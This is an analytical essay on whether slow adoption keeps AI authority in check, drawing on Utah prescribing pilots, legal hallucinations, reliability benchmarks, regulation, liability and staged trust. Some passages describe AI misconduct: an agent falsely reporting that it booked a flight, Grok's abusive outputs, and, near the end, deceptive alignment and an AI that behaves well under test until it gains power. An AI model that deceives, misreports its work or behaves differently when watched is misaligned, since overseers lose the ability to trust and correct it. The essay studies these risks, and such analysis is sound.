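In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which had not been consulted, called for the suspension of the state's pilot of AI prescription renewals. Officials refused on the grounds that a doctor was reviewing every decision, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). After months of use, the AI therefore still lacked the authority to renew prescriptions on its own.

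Results from the first five months look good, with some qualifications. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Doctronic's more widely quoted figure of 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors accepted it. The doctors worked for Doctronic. They also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to a clinician, and the company can adjust the system to approve more.

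Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarizes later data that local journalists obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. The summary does not give the number of those that a doctor approved first. Reviewers found 13 renewals in which two doctors disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. By November the state had begun its own review, using ten volunteer clinicians.

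Even a renewal can require medical judgement, because some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require blood tests for safe use. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no evidence in public documents that the AI can see a patient's test results or doctor's notes. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared the pilot with ordinary practice, in which a renewal often gets only limited individual review. That is a fair standard for judging whether the pilot makes patients worse off, but a renewal without a necessary blood test can still be unsafe.

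In October 2026 Utah allowed AI to write first-time prescriptions. Patients scan their faces with an app from Nolla Health, which grades their acne, picks one of eight creams or gels and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) sets out how supervision decreases:

- For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription before it goes out.
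- For the next 400, the AI sends the prescription and a doctor reviews it afterwards, in a weekly check.
- After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

From the 101st patient onward, the AI can prescribe a new drug before any doctor has seen the case. This fully delegates the decision to the AI, though for mild drugs whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Each prescription still has a clinician's name on it, so someone reading only the pharmacy records could think a person had made the decision.

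Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that another company, August AI, has approval for a renewal pilot that also moves from review beforehand to review afterwards. The company needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. These pilots are small, but they show that a state can delegate medical authority to AI long before most doctors use it for diagnosis.

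Doctronic and Nolla, the start-ups running these prescribing pilots, deal directly with patients rather than through hospitals. When Utah's licensing board asked whether individual doctors could opt out, the head of the state's AI office said they could not, because the choice belonged to the patient. Utah's two large hospital groups have signed agreements that let their departments propose AI pilots, but the state must approve each one. Jim Hotaling, the chief innovation officer of one of the groups, told FOX 13 that the aim was not to remove the human. A hospital's caution therefore doesn't stop AI from prescribing to its patients if the state lets a start-up do it.

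### Patients who ask a chatbot first

Patients can also bypass doctors without any change in the law. In a 2024 poll by KFF, a health-research organization, 17% of American adults said they used chatbots at least once a month for health information. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. Most of the questions may be trivial, and these figures do not measure what people did with the answers.

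Doctors see little of their patients' use of AI. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of doctors thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so. Both figures are doctors' impressions. Nearly half the doctors said they would rarely or never want patients to use AI to interpret pathology or radiology results, but patients who can see their results online can paste them into a chatbot without asking.

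If a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a drug and the patient does, no professional has checked the advice, just as if the AI had changed the prescription itself. The definition of delegated authority doesn't cover this case because the chatbot has no authority over the prescription and the patient, who isn't trained to recognize a mistake, makes the final decision.

### Lawyers, judges and invented cases

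Estimates of how many lawyers use AI vary widely. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 30% of lawyers said they used AI tools, up from 11% the year before. Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, put the figure for legal professionals in 2024 at 79%. A gap this large must come partly from differences in who answered and what they counted as use. Use rose quickly in both surveys, and it has probably risen further since.

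As in medicine, the kind of task matters more than the number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to evaluate, because each request has a clear correct answer. Preparing a court filing is harder to evaluate, because good lawyers can disagree about strategy. They expect automating this harder work to change the profession most, and benchmarks are also least informative for it.

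It is easy, however, to check whether the cases cited in a filing exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Such errors continued, and by the end of 2025 a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin contained more than 500 court decisions from around the world that deal with material invented by AI.

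Many of these cases involve people who represented themselves, so the total is weaker evidence about lawyers than it seems. It also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and it can rise because judges have started looking for them. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database without knowing how many filings people wrote with AI. The database does show that some lawyers file AI-written text without reading the cases it cites, though checking them is a basic part of the job.

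Judges' offices have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that staff had used AI to help draft the rulings. In Neals's office, a law-school intern had used ChatGPT against the judge's policy. Both rulings had gone out without the usual review.

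Neither judge had authorized AI to decide a case, but unsanctioned use still put AI-written errors into official court orders. Requiring a judge to decide did not prevent this, though it did mean that someone was still responsible for the result. Both judges withdrew the orders once the errors came to light.

Formal authority in law still belongs almost entirely to people. In American federal courts, a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, must sign each filing and can face penalties for its contents. Risk scores for defendants, which are on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, also have a limited formal role. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such a score in sentencing, but not as the determining factor. The judge, like a doctor, is formally responsible for the decision, but how much the judge relies on the score can still vary.

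AI has been given more of the work in small claims. In May 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small-claims court. The system can draft letters and court documents, but a client has to approve each step, and named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces. AI tools had caused a lot of trouble elsewhere by proposing case law, and the regulator said Garfield.Law's system would not do so because the risk of it inventing cases was too high.

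### Power, water, air traffic and nuclear plants

Infrastructure operators let machines act without human approval long before modern AI. A protective relay disconnects a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, and a nuclear reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down before anyone has read the warning. People accept this because the equipment follows fixed rules that engineers can test in advance. Premise 1 instead concerns giving the same authority to systems that learn from data and may behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions.

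Operators mainly use such systems to forecast, search and advise. Britain's electricity system operator has worked with Open Climate Fix, a nonprofit, on machine-learning forecasts of solar power, which help it decide how much other generation to keep ready. In 2025 PJM, which runs the largest power grid in the United States, announced a project with Google to use AI in processing applications to connect new power plants. Water companies use machine learning to look for leaks and plan when to run pumps.

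Nuclear plants and air traffic services have been more cautious in adopting AI. Staff at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, have an AI system that searches the plant's large collection of technical documents but doesn't operate the reactor. In Britain, the air traffic service NATS and the Alan Turing Institute have tested AI controllers on a computer model of the airspace over England, while human controllers direct the real aircraft.

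AI that only gives advice can still affect physical systems. If a grid operator trusts an AI forecast of strong sunshine and keeps too little reserve power ready, a wrong forecast could contribute to a shortage. Reserves and automatic protection limit the damage, and operators dealt with bad weather forecasts before they used AI. It would be harder to absorb the same forecasting error if many operators made it at once.

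There are exceptions in industrial control. In 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let an AI system run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. The system directly adjusted valves in a distillation process that had previously needed manual control, and the plant later adopted it for regular use. The plant gave the AI authority over dangerous equipment, but only for one process and with conventional safety systems around it.

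Official guidance discourages operators from going much further with language models. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems, and that people should remain responsible for those decisions. They also want suppliers to disclose any AI built into their products, since an operator could otherwise install AI without choosing to.

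The evidence for infrastructure is much weaker than for medicine. Guidance shows what agencies want operators to do, and single projects show what is possible, but neither gives the share of utilities that use AI or let it control equipment. Companies are also more likely to announce a successful project than a rejected one. Infrastructure operators have plausibly delegated little authority to AI, but the support for this comes from examples and the caution of regulators, since there is no count like the one for doctors.

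Premise 1 is thus false of how much AI is used, at least in medicine and law, but mostly true of how much authority it is given. Apart from a few devices such as the eye-screening program, the cases where AI has been given authority are narrow and recent. They show that AI can gain authority through a start-up or a single industrial process while most of the sector remains cautious.

| Sector | Use | Delegated authority |
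|---|---|---|
| Doctors and hospitals | 72% of surveyed American doctors use AI for at least one task, and 17% for help with diagnosis | Little: some authorized devices give a screening result alone, but doctors decide on treatment |
| Prescribing pilots in Utah | 2,317 renewal requests to Doctronic in nine months; first-time acne prescriptions since October 2026 | Doctors review each early case; later stages let the AI send prescriptions before any review |
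| Patients | 17% of American adults asked chatbots about health at least monthly in 2024 | None formally, but patients can act on the advice without a professional's check |
| Law | 30% of lawyers in one 2024 survey, 79% of legal professionals in another | Almost none: lawyers and litigants sign filings, and judges decide cases |
| Power, water, air traffic and nuclear plants | Forecasting, document search, leak detection and simulations; the share of operators is unclear | Apparently little, but the evidence is thin; an AI system controls one process in a Japanese chemical plant |

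## Whether the causes of slow adoption will last

Doctors, lawyers and grid operators already use AI, but they have been slow to transfer authority to it. Regulation, liability, the difficulty of reorganizing work and the unreliability of AI all hold them back. The second premise of the slow-adoption argument is that these causes will last as AI improves. They might not, because developers could make AI more reliable, legislatures could relax the rules, and competitors could force cautious organizations to take risks they now refuse.

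### How reliability falls as tasks get longer

The best-known measurements of the capability-reliability gap come from METR, a research nonprofit. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks and runs AI agents on the same tasks, usually six times each. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. Both describe the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works on it.

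GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users could work around the tasks it always fails if they could identify them, but the tasks with mixed results are harder to plan for.

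AI agents reach higher success rates only on much shorter tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from AI results instead of timing people, put the length of tasks that leading models complete 50% of the time at about two hours, and 80% of the time at about 40 minutes. Both lengths doubled roughly every six months. METR also finds the two trends very similar and expects the same at higher success rates. By this measure, reliability is behind capability but improving about as fast.

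METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The shape of its curve still allows a rough illustration. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve as:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the 80% horizon is a third of the 50% horizon, as in *BRIDGE*, β is about 1.26. Extending the curve to higher success rates gives these task lengths:

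| Success rate | AI with a 50% horizon of 2 hours | AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80% | 40 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99.9% | 30 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 99.999% | less than 1 second | 6 seconds |

The 16-hour column is closer to what the best current models can do. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

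On this curve, requiring an AI to fail a tenth as often means the tasks it can do are about one-sixth as long. If the length of tasks AIs can do doubles every six months, developers need about 16 months to make up for that. At that rate, AIs would succeed at a task 99.9% of the time about four years after they succeeded at it half the time. Unreliability would therefore delay the transfer of authority by years rather than decades.

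This calculation goes far beyond the data, and there are several reasons to doubt it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Below 30 minutes, an 80% horizon can double quickly with little improvement in the AI, so the matching growth rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, claims that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of ten.

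Progress could also slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that horizons grow in proportion to the computing power developers use. In its model, slower growth in computing power delays a given 80% horizon more than the same 50% horizon. METR's tasks also mostly involve software. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, as it might with a hospital's older programs.

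### Whether reliability has improved more slowly than capability

A success rate does not show whether an AI will give the same answer tomorrow, or whether it can recognize its own mistakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured these properties separately. Narayanan is also an author, so the paper comes from the camp that expects reliability to hold adoption back. It uses twelve measures in four groups, which the authors took from the practice of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries:

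- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and whether it takes similar steps at a similar cost.
- *Robustness* is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the instructions, a tool fails or data arrives in a different format.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.
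- *Safety* is how rarely it breaks rules, such as by refunding the wrong amount, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and prompted each agent afterwards to report its confidence.

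The overall score, which leaves out safety, rose only slightly in 24 months. It improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the assistant tasks, which require open-ended work such as searching the web. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence better matched their average success. But they still gave inconsistent results, and on the assistant tasks they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A doctor using such an AI might know that it is right nine times in ten but would still have to check every answer.

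These results are compatible with METR's because the two groups measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that a higher success rate would not automatically raise them. Their score for consistent results is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four. An agent can therefore lose points by learning to solve a task some of the time.

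Two of the three robustness measures, for tool failures and changes in data format, were already near their maximum, so they could raise the overall score only slightly. The authors acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that running the same models with different software might give different results. The evidence suggests that AI succeeds much more often than it did two years ago, but that its remaining failures are not much easier to foresee.

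Unpredictable failures might not matter if they become rare enough. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI would need a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999% to work alone where the stakes are high. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. METR's curve shows nearly the same pattern, so much of the disagreement is about how long each tenfold cut will take.

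Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take a long time because AI has to learn from real use, where mistakes can have serious consequences. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades because developers could safely expand their use only a little at a time. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the cars took so long because today's AI needs a lot of experience to learn a skill, and developers could reduce the amount it needs.

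### What both camps expect by 2029

The two camps have similar expectations of AI's reliability in the next few years. In their joint statement in Asterisk, they write that none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris. A human travel agent might pick an inconvenient flight but would not book one to London by accident. An AI might get lost on the airline's website, fail to book anything and then report that it had succeeded.

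Both camps expect AI to be useful where a person can check its work. They also think it possible that by 2029 nobody will be able to use it in "high-assurance settings", where an error is unacceptable, even if it outscores human experts on all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Their reason is that an AI can do well on average and still have worse failures than any person would. They don't go as far as predicting that hospitals and power companies will have to wait.

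Daniel Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors think developers will fix these flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

The two camps oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as data centers or nuclear weapons, for reasons beyond reliability. Nobody has solved alignment, and tests often fail to detect misaligned behaviour, so both camps advise treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and limiting its power accordingly. By this standard, even a perfect record in a hospital would not justify giving an AI control of a power grid.

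*AI 2027* adds that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, after rigorous proof that it is aligned or under adequate control, but this statement doesn't commit any government or company to wait for that proof.

### Regulation moves both ways

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act as rules that enforce caution. But politicians can change such rules at any time, and since 2025 they have loosened them in some cases and tightened them in others.

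The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk uses of AI, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties remain, as do older rules, such as those for medical devices.

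In the United States, software that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can review the basis for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. It no longer plans to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA also lets manufacturers of AI devices seek approval for planned updates in advance, so they don't have to apply again for each one.

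The federal government is also promoting adoption. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) treats slow adoption by large organizations as a bottleneck and names health care as an especially slow sector. It proposes test programs in which companies could try AI under relaxed rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to remove barriers to their own use of AI, though it required testing and human oversight where AI could affect people's rights or safety.

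Some states have instead tightened their rules on AI. California requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, even if the health insurer uses AI to review the request. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though therapists may still use it for administrative work. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places safety duties on developers of the most advanced models but does not address how hospitals use them. President Trump has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

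Most of the loosening of rules makes it easier to use AI as an adviser, while the California and Illinois laws reserve decisions for people. Regulation may therefore continue to limit AI's authority even as its use grows. But Utah's prescribing pilots show how easily a government can make an exception, and the AI Futures Project expects sufficiently advanced AI to help its developers persuade officials to cut red tape. A serious accident could instead lead to stricter rules. American regulators introduced new limits on trading after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock-market crash in 2010.

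### Who pays when AI makes a mistake

In malpractice cases, courts generally judge a doctor by what a competent colleague would have done. A doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice usually remains responsible for the result, just as lawyers remain responsible for filings that cite invented cases. This gives professionals a reason to check AI's work but little reason to avoid AI, because they can use it as much as they like if they sign the result. Malpractice law could even encourage doctors to use AI, because once most competent doctors consult it, a patient might sue one who didn't.

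Liability has a stronger effect where no professional signs off on the AI's work. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. A company that lets AI act alone has to pay for such mistakes itself or buy insurance against them. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI in its Utah pilot. Such insurance makes it easier to delegate authority to AI, because it turns an unpredictable loss into a regular cost. But insurers can also slow delegation by refusing cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business policies.

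Insurance can make a company less careful, because the company has less reason to prevent accidents if its insurer will pay for them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) starts from this problem, known as moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by charging risky clients more, making clients bear part of each loss, inspecting their work or requiring safety measures. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, thinks these measures could do the most good for catastrophic risks, where ordinary market pressure is weakest.

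Liability is least effective at deterring the largest harms. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, its owners can lose at most $100 billion, so the other 98% of the damage gives them no additional financial reason to be careful. Insurance could restore some of that incentive, but policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Trout proposes that the government require developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a specialized insurer that they own jointly. He does not expect such an insurer to form without this requirement. Until it exists, the threat of lawsuits will do more to limit hospitals' everyday use of AI than to prevent developers' most dangerous mistakes.

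### Reorganizing work around AI

The usual precedent for organizational inertia is the slow electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Owners had to redesign their buildings, give workers more autonomy, and learn from experiments across many industries.

The AI Futures Project replies that people can use a language model much as they would use a human assistant, so it requires far less reorganization. A hospital installing a sepsis alarm had to hold long meetings, pay a vendor, connect the software to its records and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what could go wrong. The rapid spread of chatbots among doctors supports this argument, at least where AI only gives advice.

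Even a capable assistant has to learn how an organization works before anyone can leave it in charge. METR compares its AI agents with new hires or freelancers, not with experienced employees who know the project. It found that the agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Before a hospital lets AI prescribe, it also has to decide which cases the AI may handle, who watches for mistakes and how to stop the AI. Future AI could shorten the process by learning much of what it needs from records and conversations, but the hospital's managers would still have to agree on the new arrangements.

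A new company can avoid much of this work because it has no old routines to change. Doctronic and the English law firm Garfield.Law built their services around AI from the start.

### Which limits people can remove

Some of these limits are technical, and changing a law can't make today's models dependable. Even when a model is dependable, proving it takes time. To be 95% confident that an AI fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a hospital would need about 3,000 representative cases in a row without a failure. For one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, so at that rate even the smaller test would take almost four years. A major update to the model could mean starting the test again.

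More capable AI could speed up some of this testing, for instance by simulating patients, but researchers would still have to show that the simulated patients resemble real ones. AI also cannot shorten a trial meant to show how patients are doing five years later.

Demanding such proof is a choice, however. No technical obstacle prevents a hospital from giving authority to an AI that fails once in 50 cases, and it may reasonably do so if its doctors fail as often. Governments also choose which decisions to reserve for people and who pays for mistakes. Organizations can't change their habits quickly, but they can decide to start, and will have more reason to if competitors are gaining from AI.

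Utah's prescription-renewal pilot shows how quickly these choices can change. Doctronic had its legal exemption and insurance before the pilot produced any evidence of how reliably the AI handles renewals.

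## Whether early failures are found and corrected in time

The third premise of the slow-adoption argument is that people find and correct an AI's faults while its authority is still limited. Utah's first prescribing pilot limited the AI's authority by starting with renewals of drugs that a clinician had already chosen, which is a fairly safe place for an AI to make its first mistakes.

### Trust in stages

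Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that if trust is extended in stages, a careless or over-literal system will fail in minor work, where it can do little damage. This works well for faults that appear often enough. If a fault appears at random in one task out of 1,000, the chance that it appears at least once in 5,000 minor tasks is over 99%. But minor work can't reveal a fault that appears only in major work. If an AI has a fault that appears only when it chooses which districts lose power in a heatwave, a power company won't find it by having the AI draft letters, even a million of them.

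Somebody also has to act on the failures. After an update in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The AI Futures Project points out that the chatbot was offline only briefly, and that millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. The failure was public and clearly Grok's, but users did not wait for proof that it had improved.

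### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of safety being rewarded is self-driving cars. They compare four companies and find that the more careful ones did better in the market.

Uber was the least careful. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was watching a video on her phone. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

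In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor think the loss of its permits was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, the market leader.

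Tesla doesn't fit the pattern as well. Critics have often accused it of using customers as test drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the consequences of this attitude for the company remained to be seen. Tesla has since launched a robotaxi, the Cybercab, in Austin. Federal regulators opened an investigation one day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Regulators reacted quickly, but a company with an aggressive reputation was still expanding eight years after Herzberg's death.

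The evidence for Waymo's safety is much better than the evidence for any AI in medicine or law. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in about three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, and in 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week.

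Waymo makes these calculations itself, but it has to report its crashes to the federal regulator, and it publishes the data for others to check. The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The record is still too short for us to learn much from it about the worst crashes. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so we would expect only about three deaths in 271 million miles.

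The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have had serious trouble with roadworks. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and suspended freeway rides in May 2026 because cars had driven into construction zones. Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. In November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic.

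The DMV then banned Waymo from California's freeways, and Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other American markets. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the agency complained that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action.

Waymo's cars also illegally passed school buses while the buses' red lights were flashing. Waymo said it had corrected the software on every affected car by November 2025. A year later, the federal regulator began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

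These episodes support staged trust, but they also show that faults are easier to notice than to fix. People saw the cars in the construction zones, nobody was hurt in the November incident near Burlingame, and the regulator withdrew permission for freeways while letting the cars continue on ordinary streets. However, Waymo had known about the fault for about six months and had every reason to fix it, and it did not learn that the repair had failed until its cars were among construction workers again.

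California could wait for a better repair because passengers can take another taxi. A hospital that had replaced its pharmacists with an AI would find it much harder to switch the AI off.

### The Flash Crash

Financial regulators learned a lot from the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when American share prices, already down about 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

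The two federal market regulators published their joint findings that September. A mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth among themselves. This increased the trading volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, even though few other people wanted to buy.

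Each program followed its instructions, and the crash came from how they interacted. Testing any one program alone would probably have missed it.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. Meanwhile, some shares had sold for as little as a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

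Regulators extended the pause that had worked in Chicago to the shares of large companies. Within about six weeks they had approved a circuit breaker that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced this with a rule that blocks trades outside a moving price band. They also lowered the thresholds at which the whole market stops, because the fall in May had not been large enough to trigger the old ones.

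The new rules also had faults. On one day in August 2015 they caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses, which made it hard to price funds that held the paused shares. The exchanges had to revise the procedure for restarting trading.

Regulators did not need a complete explanation of the crash to do any of this. In 2015 prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. The original findings had not mentioned this, but a circuit breaker works regardless of who caused the fall. It also helped that exchanges could reverse much of the damage by cancelling trades, since a hospital cannot undo an overdose in the same way.

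### Social media

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer a counter-example, the AI programs that choose what people see on social media. Many people blame these programs for serious harm to society. The companies arguably paid too little attention to safety, and competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on recommendations even more. Regulators were slow to act. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, but no country barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the major platforms until Australia did in December 2025.

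Social media differs from self-driving cars mainly in that its harms are hard to trace to a cause. After a robotaxi hits someone, investigators can go through the car's recordings second by second. If a teenager who uses Instagram becomes depressed, nobody can check whether she would have become depressed without it.

Experiments are of limited help in finding early failures. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months around the 2020 American election. The users' political polarization did not measurably change. This doesn't rule out that the ranking programs had increased polarization, because the users still lived among friends, politicians and newspapers that had spent years adapting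 to those programs.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that society has had more than a century to develop expectations about safe transport. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

Social media is a difficult case for premise 3 because people had almost two decades to find and correct its faults, yet researchers still disagree about what those faults are.

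### Which failures people can learn from

Taken together, these cases suggest five conditions for learning from early failures:

- *Visible:* somebody notices that something has gone wrong. Construction workers can't miss a robotaxi driving toward them.
- *Attributable:* people can trace the harm to the system well enough to act. This is where social media differs most from cars.
- *Small:* the early failure does far less damage than the one it warns about.
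- *Reversible:* people can withdraw the system and recover from what it did.
- *Not simultaneous:* the failure happens in a few places first, so the others have time to respond.

Slow adoption helps with the last three, partly because the old way of working remains available. It does little to make a failure visible or to show who caused it.

People learn only part of what they need to know from an early failure, even an informative one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes four steps in a catastrophe: the initial failure, its spread, the breakdown of the barriers meant to stop it, and the loss of any means of recovery. The paper argues that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path. Waymo's engineers learned from its incidents how a car misreads a closed lane, but not what would happen if every vehicle in a city misread one on the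 same morning.

Different routes to catastrophe meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Route to catastrophe | Conditions probably met | Conditions probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in AI that runs power grids | Visible and usually attributable; small if one region goes first | Reversible, if operators can no longer run the grid by hand; not simultaneous, if they share a model |
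| Gradual loss of human influence | Small and reversible in the early years | Visible and attributable |
| A pathogen designed with AI | Failed attempts may do little harm | Visible, because attackers hide their attempts; reversible, once the disease spreads |
| An AI that behaves well until it has enough power | Perhaps none | Visible until it acts, and perhaps reversible afterwards |

Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for accidents in a sector that adopts AI gradually and keeps its old methods as a backup. Such accidents account for most of the harm that hospitals and power companies worry about. The last row of the table is the hardest case for the argument, because a clean record there adds to the danger.

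### Systems that recognize a test

Staged trust assumes that good behaviour in a test or a minor job predicts good behaviour later. The main objection is that a system may behave well because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a version of this called deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims until it has enough power to pursue others. They acknowledge that researchers have observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models.

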